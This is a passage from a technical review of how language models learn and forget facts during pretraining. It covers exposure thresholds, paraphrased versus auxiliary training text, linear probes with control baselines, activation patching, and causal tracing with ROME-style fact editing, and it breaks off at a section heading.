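The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model when Chang and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for both. It also seemed to retain the gains longer. On the test used above, the estimated threshold at the middle checkpoint was 87 billion tokens for the 7B model and 22 billion for the 1B model.

Checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained about the same amount from an exposure. When passages were repeated, the latest 7B checkpoint forgot more slowly, but this advantage disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same learning rate. Chang and colleagues infer that more data helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, while the model's ability to learn a given fact stays the same.

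*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that late checkpoints are worse at acquiring and retaining new knowledge. It links this to fewer of the model's stored memory vectors contributing to its computation. Artificially increasing the number that contribute in late checkpoints tended to improve both abilities. The experiments used a continual-learning setup rather than a resumed pretraining run, which may explain the different result. Neither study found that late checkpoints learn new facts more readily.

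Chang and colleagues also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure then had a larger effect, as expected when a passage makes up 16 times as much of the batch. Forgetting was generally faster, and on the same test the threshold fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. They take this as an argument for large batches. But a smaller batch also contains fewer tokens, and measured in steps the threshold fell only by about half, from some 20,000 to about 9,400. Most of the 35-fold drop therefore comes from measuring in tokens. They also restarted the optimiser for these runs, which made the first steps unstable.

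### Rare facts in ordinary text

Chang and colleagues use the threshold to explain why language models know little about obscure subjects. A fact that appeared once every 87 billion tokens would come up about 17 times in 1.5 trillion tokens, but by their account the model would never learn it. This remains a hypothesis, since they kept the interval at 100 steps throughout, and they note that the real threshold probably varies with the number of related facts in the data.

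Evidence from real facts partly supports them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in the training text with how often OLMo recalled them at six checkpoints. In every language, OLMo was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this relationship appeared early and strengthened over time. The result is consistent with the threshold, but also with any account in which seeing a fact more often helps the model learn it.

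*LMEnt* (2025) studies how models of up to one billion weights learn and forget individual facts. The models were trained on Wikipedia text in which every mention of a person, place or thing is labelled, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The labels let researchers count how often a subject and its answer appear together between two checkpoints, even when the text doesn't name them. The largest model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in an interval of 20,000 steps and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times, so frequency cannot be the only factor. However, a fact counted as learned after one correct answer, so some of the rare successes may be good guesses, especially for relations with few common answers, such as a person's religion.

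Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, instead adjusted the exposure until the model learned. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens and used four of Chang and colleagues' passages, each in 10,000 paraphrases. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured the model's average probability on 16 questions. The program inserted more texts if this average was below a slowly rising target and fewer if it was above.

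By the end, the average probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The program had inserted 26 million tokens, with each passage accounting for 0.003% of the training data. If a paraphrase has 500 tokens, each passage had about 13,000 exposures, far more than the 20 in the example above. A burst of exposures near the end would probably have taken fewer tokens, but the program had to keep the probability close to the target throughout the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also followed the loss on individual batches of ordinary text and found the familiar pattern of sudden improvement followed by substantial forgetting.

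In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study why a small model needs more frequent reminders. They trained simple networks on a mixture of regression tasks and withheld one rare task for long stretches, while keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task at each exposure and lost it before the next, whereas wide networks accumulated it. They argue that a wide network has room to learn the common tasks well, so those tasks then produce only weak weight updates, which do little damage to what the network has learned about the rare one. Among OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, only the larger ones learned rare and complex tasks inserted into pretraining. These experiments used tasks rather than facts, but the result fits the higher threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated for their larger model.

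### Repetition, paraphrase and auxiliary views

Varied wording had a much smaller effect in OLMo than in the biography experiments, where it determined whether a model could answer questions. Chang and colleagues found that identical repeats raised the log-probability more than paraphrases on all three tests, but the model lost those gains faster, and after 2,000 steps the two schedules had reached similar levels. With paraphrases, the gap between copied and reworded test sentences almost vanished.

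Chang and colleagues see the slower forgetting with paraphrases as one reason that removing duplicates from training data helps. The support for this is uneven. At the middle 7B checkpoint, the slope for memorisation was 0.25 with repeats and 0.21 with paraphrases. For reworded sentences, the slopes were 0.25 and 0.23, and the estimated threshold was no longer with paraphrases than with repeats. In the 1B model at the same stage, forgetting was slightly faster with paraphrases on two of the three tests. When they trained the three 7B checkpoints at a constant learning rate and a small batch size, neither schedule had a consistent advantage.

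Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, propose that batch size explains why this result conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's. They trained OLMo 2 models on new documents mixed with general text. With 64 sequences per batch, a model trained on identical copies improved for about 20 exposures, then overfitted and got much worse. With nine paraphrases, it improved until about 40 exposures. With 256 sequences per batch, training on identical copies worked nearly as well as training on paraphrases for questions that required inference, apparently because the extra general text also prevents overfitting. Paraphrasing helped only models with at least seven billion weights.

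Chang and colleagues used 2,048 sequences per batch and Allen-Zhu and Li used 96, so the explanation fits the direction of both results. It could also explain why Chang and colleagues' small-batch runs showed no clear benefit, since those runs stopped at ten exposures, before overfitting would have set in. But Allen-Zhu and Li trained from random weights on biographies alone, and Lee and colleagues did not vary batch size in that setting.

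Their main experiment tests whether a model learns more from reworded copies of a document or from texts that explain it in other ways. They chose 36 documents published after OLMo 2's training data ended: 12 computer science papers, 12 legal opinions and 12 medical case reports. For each document, a language model wrote what they call auxiliary views, which were textbook chapters, blog posts, and forum-style questions and answers. They tested the trained models on 6,435 sentences about stated facts and 430 that required inference, and on multiple-choice versions of most of these.

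The experiment closest to real pretraining resumed training OLMo 2 7B from step 925,000 with its original optimiser state, data and schedule, and inserted text at each of 100 steps. All four conditions used the same number of tokens about the documents, so a model trained on auxiliary views received fewer copies of the original.

| Inserted text | Stated facts, log-probability | Stated facts, multiple choice | Inference, log-probability | Inference, multiple choice |
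|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Original only | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| The same with auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Adding auxiliary views improved both inference and recall of stated facts. The improvement in recall is more surprising, because the views contained only 33% of the exact phrases needed for the factual tests, compared with 70% for the original documents. The strength of the model that wrote the views made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried 11 versions, and all of them led to better factual accuracy than paraphrases alone. Accuracy rose with the amount of text the writing model produced but was unrelated to how much that model knew about the subject.

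The size of the effect depends on what the comparison holds fixed. To equalise the number of tokens, Lee and colleagues repeated the originals and paraphrases many times, which may have disadvantaged those conditions. When they removed this repetition in another 7B experiment, adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases raised factual accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.2%, which could be chance. Training on auxiliary views alone still gave 39.9% factual accuracy. On inference, it gave 46.5%, compared with 41.5% for paraphrases. The advantage was small or absent in the 1B model and grew with model size up to 32B.

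Their runs also ended with the last insertion, so they measured acquisition but not retention. It is still unknown whether models forget a fact learned from a textbook chapter more slowly than one learned from copies.

*FictionalQA* (2025) offers similar evidence. It trained models on documents about invented events and, separately, on plain lists of the same facts. The lists improved question answering the least, although they stated the facts most directly.

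### What the log-probability leaves open

If log-probability rises after an exposure, the update changed the model's predictions, but some of the change may have little to do with the particular fact. Banaei and colleagues could measure this because they held out a matching document for every one they inserted. Papers from the research archive gained 0.023 nats per token from their own insertion, while held-out papers from the same archive gained 0.042 just from training on the others. Chang and colleagues had no matched passages, so some of the gains they measured may come from greater familiarity with the style of the passages or with names such as Zorgon, which occur in several test sentences.

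A fall is just as ambiguous. The weights that stored the fact may have changed, or they may be intact while changes elsewhere make other words more likely, and both would produce the same forgetting curve. The choice of output matters too. In the table, the best text for learning stated facts depends on whether it is judged by multiple-choice scores or log-probabilities. In experiments that taught a model one fact after another, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that the log-probability of a statement could stay above its original level after the model could no longer answer questions about it.

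Lee and colleagues compared the feed-forward weights before and after training. In the 7B model, training on auxiliary views changed the middle and final layers more than training on copies of the original did, but it changed layers 16 to 24 less. Much of this change may be unrelated to the facts, and the weights kept changing after performance had levelled off. To find out whether the model still contains a fact at the bottom of the forgetting curve, researchers would have to look for it in the activations at that checkpoint. Chang and colleagues did not do this.

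## Reading facts from internal states with probes

Probes can show where a trained model stores a fact, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's work with invented biographies. Probing successive checkpoints can also show when the information becomes available, even if the model doesn't yet output it.

### Fitting a probe at each checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model learns which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. The procedure is as follows:

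1. Set aside 500 of the athletes for testing.
2. Choose a layer and a token. The last token of the name is a natural choice, because in the standard account of recall the early layers gather the subject's attributes there.
3. Run every name through a checkpoint without changing its weights, and record the vector *h* at the chosen place.
4. Fit a classifier to the vectors and sports of the other 1,000 athletes.
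5. Measure its accuracy on the 500 test athletes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at the next checkpoint with the same athletes, layer and token, but a new classifier.

If the probe is linear, the classifier computes

*p* = softmax(*A h* + *b*)

The matrix *A* has one row for each sport. Multiplying a row by *h* and adding the matching entry of *b* gives that sport's score, and the softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%.

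In Pythia 2.8B, *h* has 2,560 entries, so the probe has 7,683 numbers to fit. Because each vector has more entries than there are training athletes, the probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. High accuracy on the training athletes is therefore not evidence that *h* indicates their sports. The probe isn't given the labels of held-out athletes, so if it predicts their sports well, something in *h* must indicate them.

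This design requires many subjects to share each object. It doesn't work for capitals, because a probe can't learn to predict "Paris" if France is in the test set and no other country has the same capital. Gekhman and colleagues' probe avoids this problem by scoring proposed answers.

If the probe's accuracy rises from one checkpoint to the next, an athlete's sport has become easier to read linearly at that layer and token. The model may have learned the facts between those checkpoints, or it may have stored them earlier in a form that a linear probe can't read, or moved them from another layer. It may also have learned only that certain names are common in countries where a certain sport is popular. The accuracy curve is an average over athletes, so dating a particular fact requires following the probe's predictions for that athlete.

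Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint matters because a model can change how it represents information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model as it went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe fitted only at the start fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. A researcher who used just the first probe would have overestimated how much information the model had lost.

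### Control tasks and selectivity

The main objection to probes is that the classifier may learn the labels itself, whether or not the model represents them. A sufficiently flexible classifier with enough training data can do this for any labels, as long as the vector still identifies the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

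On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units were almost equally accurate, but their selectivity was very different:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

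This is one reason most researchers prefer linear probes, although even these memorised a lot. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to tell which word is present. The same could happen between checkpoints, so a small rise in accuracy need not mean that the model represents the property better.

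*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random tags produce a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the model's vectors, so a probe that has to memorise the labels scores worse.

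For facts, the standard control task adds little if the test subjects are new. No probe can predict a random label for an athlete who wasn't in its training set, so accuracy on the control task falls to chance. Testing on new subjects therefore rules out memorisation, but not shortcuts such as guessing an athlete's sport from the nationality their name suggests.

A better control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state into another run will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones,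 so they detected more than position. A study of athletes could likewise shuffle the sport labels only among people whose names suggest the same country.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Another remedy is to run the same probe on a model with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, the language model's training contributed little to the result.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, show how much this can matter. They gave eight pretrained models technical drawings as text, listing lines, circles and other shapes with their coordinates. One probe predicted the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Another predicted whether the drawing had too few constraints to fix its shape, the right number or too many. They also trained classifiers directly on the drawings' numbers, without a language model. The scores are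 macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes and has a maximum of 1.

| | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Best classifier on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Probe on untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Probe on pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Pretraining seems to have improved the prediction of a drawing's status by about 0.4 compared with chance, but by only 0.04 to 0.05 compared with untrained models of the same design. An untrained model's random layers still combine the input numbers in many non-linear ways, and a linear probe can pick out useful combinations. For relations between shapes, pretraining added 0.17 to 0.22, so the models had learned something relevant to those relations.

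Shuffled labels would not have revealed the problem, because a probe does badly on them whether the real labels reflect what the model learned in training or what anyone could compute from the input. The baseline has limits too, because Liang and colleagues used only one set of random weights per model and took the status labels from a simple count of constraints, which can be wrong when some constraints are redundant.

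In this study, the drawings contain the answers. A prompt with only an athlete's name gives an untrained model much less information, so its baseline should be lower, though it may still be above chance because names carry hints. In Pythia, a curve that starts at step 0 includes this untrained baseline.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, use this comparison to separate two claims. In their terms, information is decodable if a linear probe can extract it from a frozen pretrained model. It is emergent only if it comes from the pretrained transformer weights, which requires the probe to do better than on an untrained model of the same design. They studied grammar and meaning rather than facts: given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", a probe had to mark the words that answer it. They trained four models on Wikipedia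 text, with 0.4 million to 57 million weights in their transformer layers, and expressed the contribution of pretraining as

(frozen − untrained) / (fully fine-tuned − untrained)

The largest model scored 44.7 when pretrained and frozen, 26.1 when untrained and 65.8 after fine-tuning all weights, so its ratio is (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47. The smallest model had a higher ratio, 0.60, despite a lower frozen score of 36.4, because fine-tuning helped it less. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much information a model contains.

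Griffiths and Musolesi froze the models in this comparison except for the token embeddings, which they let training adjust mainly so that the model could process an unfamiliar separator between question and sentence. When they allowed only the separator's embedding to change, the advantage over untrained models shrank from between 12 and 19 points to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two largest models. In the two smallest, it was no longer distinguishable from zero. They suggest that adjusting a single token may not be enough for such small models. Even so, most of the original advantage depended on adapting the embeddings to the task.

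They also fitted separate probes to every layer at every fifth pass through the training text. Scores levelled off at about 17 for the smallest model and 30 for the largest, within the first 10 to 20 passes.

### Grammar before facts in RoBERTa

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated such tests over pretraining before the Pythia suite existed. For *Probing Across Time*, they retrained RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in hidden words in a text, and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. Scores on linear probes for parts of speech, phrases and similar properties made 97% of their total improvement in the first fifth of training. Scores on tests of facts and common sense rose more slowly and were less stable, and most took over half of training to reach 97% of their best value.

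The order is plausible, but Liu and colleagues tested the two kinds of knowledge differently. For linguistic knowledge, they trained classifiers on a weighted combination of all layers. For facts, they had the model fill in a blank, as in "Barack Obama was born in [blank]", and counted an answer only if the right word ranked first in the whole vocabulary. A classifier might have been able to decode a fact long before the model passed that test.

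They partly checked this with a separate linguistic test that used no classifier, in which the model had to give a grammatical sentence a higher score than an ungrammatical one. Several grammatical rules appeared just as early in this test, so the trained probes alone don't explain the fast linguistic learning. But choosing between two sentences is much easier than naming one word out of tens of thousands. A fair comparison of facts and grammar would require fitting the same kind of probe for both, with matched numbers of classes and training examples.

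### How often a pair must occur

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts directly and connected them to the training text. They didn't train a classifier. For each of 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, they tested whether one linear formula could stand in for the model's own computation:

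*o* ≈ *W s* + *b*

Here *s* is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector from which the model predicts the object. To get *W*, they measured how small changes in *s* change *o* in the model itself, and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. Because *W* describes a computation, it can be applied to objects that were not among the examples, unlike a classifier, which is limited to a fixed list of classes.

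They then tested the formula by changing the model's internal state. In a prompt about which instrument Miles Davis plays, they used *W* in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work. Merullo and colleagues prefer this score to checking whether the formula and the model agree, because an early checkpoint may give the same answer to almost everything, and the formula can then match it easily.

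They applied the test to eight checkpoints of OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, and to the finished GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they also counted how often each subject and object had appeared together in a training sequence by that point. The causality score correlated strongly with this count (*r* = 0.82), and less with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared by itself. Average scores rose above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Relations that had passed this count by the first checkpoint were usually already linear at that point.

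In OLMo-7B, the stage of training made little difference once a relation had reached the threshold. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model forgets between exposures, because the intervals here are short. A thousand occurrences are on average 41 million tokens apart over 41 billion tokens of training, and 2 billion apart over 2 trillion. Both intervals are far below the 87 billion tokens at which Chang and colleagues expected learning to fail.

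The threshold applies to a relation's average, so it can't be used to tell when a particular fact becomes linear. Merullo and colleagues tried to predict frequencies from their linearity measures. Their estimates of how often an object such as "The Beatles" appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their estimates for specific subject-object pairs were barely better than guessing the average. They didn't change the training text, so they make no claim that frequency causes a relation to become linear. Frequent relations may differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

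A linear relation and correct recall usually develop together, but not always. At one point in training, OLMo-7B had a causality score of 65% for the country a food comes from, but its accuracy was only 42% with five examples in the prompt. For stars and their constellations, accuracy was 84% but the causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in all of the training text. The model therefore recalls some facts in a way that this linear formula doesn't capture, and a method that detects only linear structure would give too late a date for when the model learned them, or miss them.

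### Information supplied in the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha probed five Pythia models over the course of pretraining for information given in the prompt, not for stored facts. Each prompt lists several pairs of an entity and a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. The pairs are drawn at random every time, so neither the probe nor the model can have learned the answer beforehand. The probe reads a middle layer at the last token of the question. With six pairs in the prompt, guessing at random among the listed tasks gives 17% accuracy.

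In the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, the probe's accuracy rose over training and ended between 65% and 71%. In the models with 160 million and 410 million weights, it showed no reliable rise and ended close to 17%. The analysis excludes the 2.8-billion model because some of its published checkpoints had identical weights. The OLMo 2 data suggest a similar rise in two of three sizes, but the code that produced them isn't available, so others can't check how the layers were chosen.

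The result shows that larger models become better at making the prompt's associations available where they are needed. It can't show when a model learned a fact such as France's capital, which the model must retrieve from its weights, because a model could be good at using associations from the prompt and poor at retrieving facts from its weights, or the reverse.

The choice of layer greatly affects a probe's measured accuracy. When Ravulapalli and Chadha wrote a second implementation for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and selected the layer on separate data, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model reached only 61%. The probe was right on 95% of the prompts that the finished model got wrong. They found no evidence that the probe's accuracy started to rise before the model's, but the probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so they may have missed an earlier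 start.

### From decodable to used

These errors don't prove that the model encoded the right answer but failed to use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the right answer is A or B, and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, even though a probe on its internal state can be right every time. But B's score also reveals the right answer, so no information is lost on the way to the output, and the scores are just badly calibrated.

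To test for a real loss of information, they trained one classifier on the model's final internal state and another on its scores for the possible answers. They detected no advantage for the internal state on 193 errors by the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model, but with only 20 training examples per answer, the test could have missed one. It is also unclear whether the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in factual questions reflects a real loss, because they compared a trained probe with answer probabilities that they had not calibrated in this way.

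Liang and colleagues also found a large gap between probe results and models' answers. On the same pairs of shapes, their probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Part of the gap came from bias toward particular labels. Mistral-7B, for example, gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this bias raised the models' scores to between 0.14 and 0.38. Fine-tuning on only 400 examples raised the scores of three models to between 0.64 and 0.70. These models may have learned to report information they already had, but the improvement doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning can also change the internal representation.

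An intervention can help show what the model does with its activations, provided the outcome measured is the model's own answer. Liang and colleagues damaged the input, restored the original activations for one shape, and checked whether the probe's prediction recovered. This test shows that the probe depends on those activations, but it reveals little about what the model does with them. When they instead shifted activations towards a different label and measured the model's answers, they could not reliably control those answers.

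Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured the model's answers. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector to the internal state that pointed from the model's answer towards the probe's. In the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random vector of the same length. At step 8,000, it corrected only 56 of 298, but a vector pointing towards the true answer corrected 239. Adding a vector could therefore already change the model's answers at that step, so the later improvement may reflect a more accurate probe, although they also used different layers at different checkpoints. And a model can respond to an added vector without normally relying on that direction.

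Merullo and colleagues' causality test comes closest to what is needed for stored facts, since it covers several checkpoints and measures the model's own output. But it too shows only that an edit can produce a new answer, not that the model needs the linear information to produce the old one. The missing test is to delete, at each checkpoint, only the part of the subject's vector from which a probe can read the object, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the probability of the correct object falls. Deleting a random part of the same size would show how much of the fall is general damage, and asking about the subject's other attributes would show whether the deletion affected only that fact. If the correct object stayed just as likely, the model would be getting it in some other way, however well the probe had worked.

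## Finding which internal states cause an answer with activation patching

Unlike a probe, activation patching changes an internal state and measures the effect on the model's own answer.

### Three runs and a recovery score

For "The capital of France is", the experiment could go as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80. The researcher saves all the activations.
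2. In the corrupted run, the researcher hides the subject, for example by replacing "France" with "Italy". The probability of "Paris" falls to 0.05.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and token the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers continue from there, and "Paris" gets a probability of 0.50.

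The recovery score is the share of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of where the answer can be restored. The scores don't add up to 1, because the same information passes through many states on its way to the output.

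Computing the score from log-probabilities instead of probabilities changes it to ln 10 / ln 16, or 0.83, for the same three runs. The score is also unreliable at checkpoints where the model has barely learned the fact. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.06 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, a meaningless change of 0.005 counts as 50% recovery. A study of training therefore needs to report the raw probabilities too.

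### Restoring a state and removing it

Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether that state is enough to restore the answer, given everything else in the run. Noising does the reverse, copying a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the clean state is necessary for the answer.

Restoring a state and removing it can give different results. If two attention heads both carry "Paris" to the final position and either one is enough, restoring one head brings the answer back, but removing one leaves the answer intact. If the model needs both heads, removing one destroys the answer, but restoring only one has no effect.

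*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) uses patching in both directions to find the connections that make GPT-Neo-125M, a small model trained on the Pile, recite Wikipedia sentences from its training text. The connections that prevented recitation also worked on code, emails and web pages, while those that caused it were more specific to one kind of text. The study tested memorised strings rather than factual triples, but the same difference could arise with facts.

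Removing a component can also mislead when the model has backup components, which contribute little in a normal run and more when another component is missing. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and head B adds 0.5. If the researcher removes A and B's contribution rises to 2.5, the total falls by only 1, and A looks a third as important as it is. To detect this, the researcher can hold B at its normal value while removing A, or remove both. Backups are especially important when comparing checkpoints. If one develops between two checkpoints, removing A will do less damage at the later one even if A works exactly as before, and recall may seem to have moved away from A.

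### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used patching to locate facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They called their version causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. They used 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". To corrupt a prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

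The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream at one layer and token at a time. Restoring it near the end of the computation, at the last token of the prompt, naturally helped, since the model reads its prediction from there. The surprise was a second peak much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring only the state at layer 15 there raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, or 47% of what the noise had removed. (The paper's appendix implies a smaller rise of 6.5 points.)

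A residual stream state contains the output of every layer below it, so this peak doesn't show which layers produced the useful information. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, with the largest effect around layer 17, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

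They also restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that these states affect the answer through the feed-forward layers above them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made much less difference.

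These results fit the standard account of recall, but they are averages, and some facts behave differently. For the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Attention in the first layers at the subject's last token seemed to matter more in GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, as it did in the Qwen models that Choe and colleagues tested. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer model trained on synthetic data and found that the first feed-forward layer had the larger effect. That is consistent with Meng and colleagues' result, but two layers are too few to tell an early peak from a middle one.

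The choice of corruption affects what tracing can find. Noise hides almost everything about the subject, whereas replacing France with Italy removes only what distinguishes the two. A state that only indicates that the subject is a country will be much the same in the France and Italy runs, so patching it has little effect, even if the answer depends on it. Noise avoids this problem, but the altered embeddings no longer correspond to any real word, and later layers may respond to them in unusual ways.

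Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings barely impaired the answer, which left little for patching to restore. The other kinds gave smaller effects than the original noise but broadly the same pattern. In a study of checkpoints, researchers would have to rescale the noise for each checkpoint, since a fixed amount corrupts the prompt less if the embeddings have grown.

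### Localisation and editing

Causal tracing finds activations that carry an answer, but a fact must be stored in weights. Meng and colleagues tried to bridge this gap by editing. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer as an associative memory, much like the one that Nichani and colleagues analyse. The key *k* is the vector that enters this matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value *v* is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model name the new object. The edit then replaces *W* with

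*W* + (*v* − *W k*) (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Multiplying this matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps the outputs for other keys as close as possible to their original values.

ROME worked well in the middle layers that tracing had pointed to, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of storage. But if tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact has the strongest tracing effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they calculated the recovery score for feed-forward outputs at each layer, using windows of five layers. They then edited the fact at one layer at a time and measured

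rewrite score = (probability of the new object after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the recovery score and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the recovery score raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range in which researchers normally edit, yet editing inside that range still worked.

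The experiment may have left tracing little to predict, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance that the choice of layer explained must therefore come from failed edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried tasks more like tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing helped most in the task with noise, where it explained about 3% more of the variance.

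Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at other layers. A fact could be stored in many layers but happens to be stored in only some of them. Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the original fact. It also doesn't settle whether the old answer survives elsewhere in the model.

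Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows which states carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, which is a different question from where to edit the fact. Causal tracing is still useful for studying training. If the peak moves from layer 8 to layer 15 between two checkpoints, the information now takes effect at a different point in the computation. But the move doesn't prove that the stored fact has moved to other weights, and it is a poor guide to where an edit would work. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examine the same problem in methods that try to remove knowledge by changing only selected weights. They argue that earlier evaluations had not tested thoroughly enough whether these methods remove the targeted knowledge while preserving the rest.

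### A cheaper approximation

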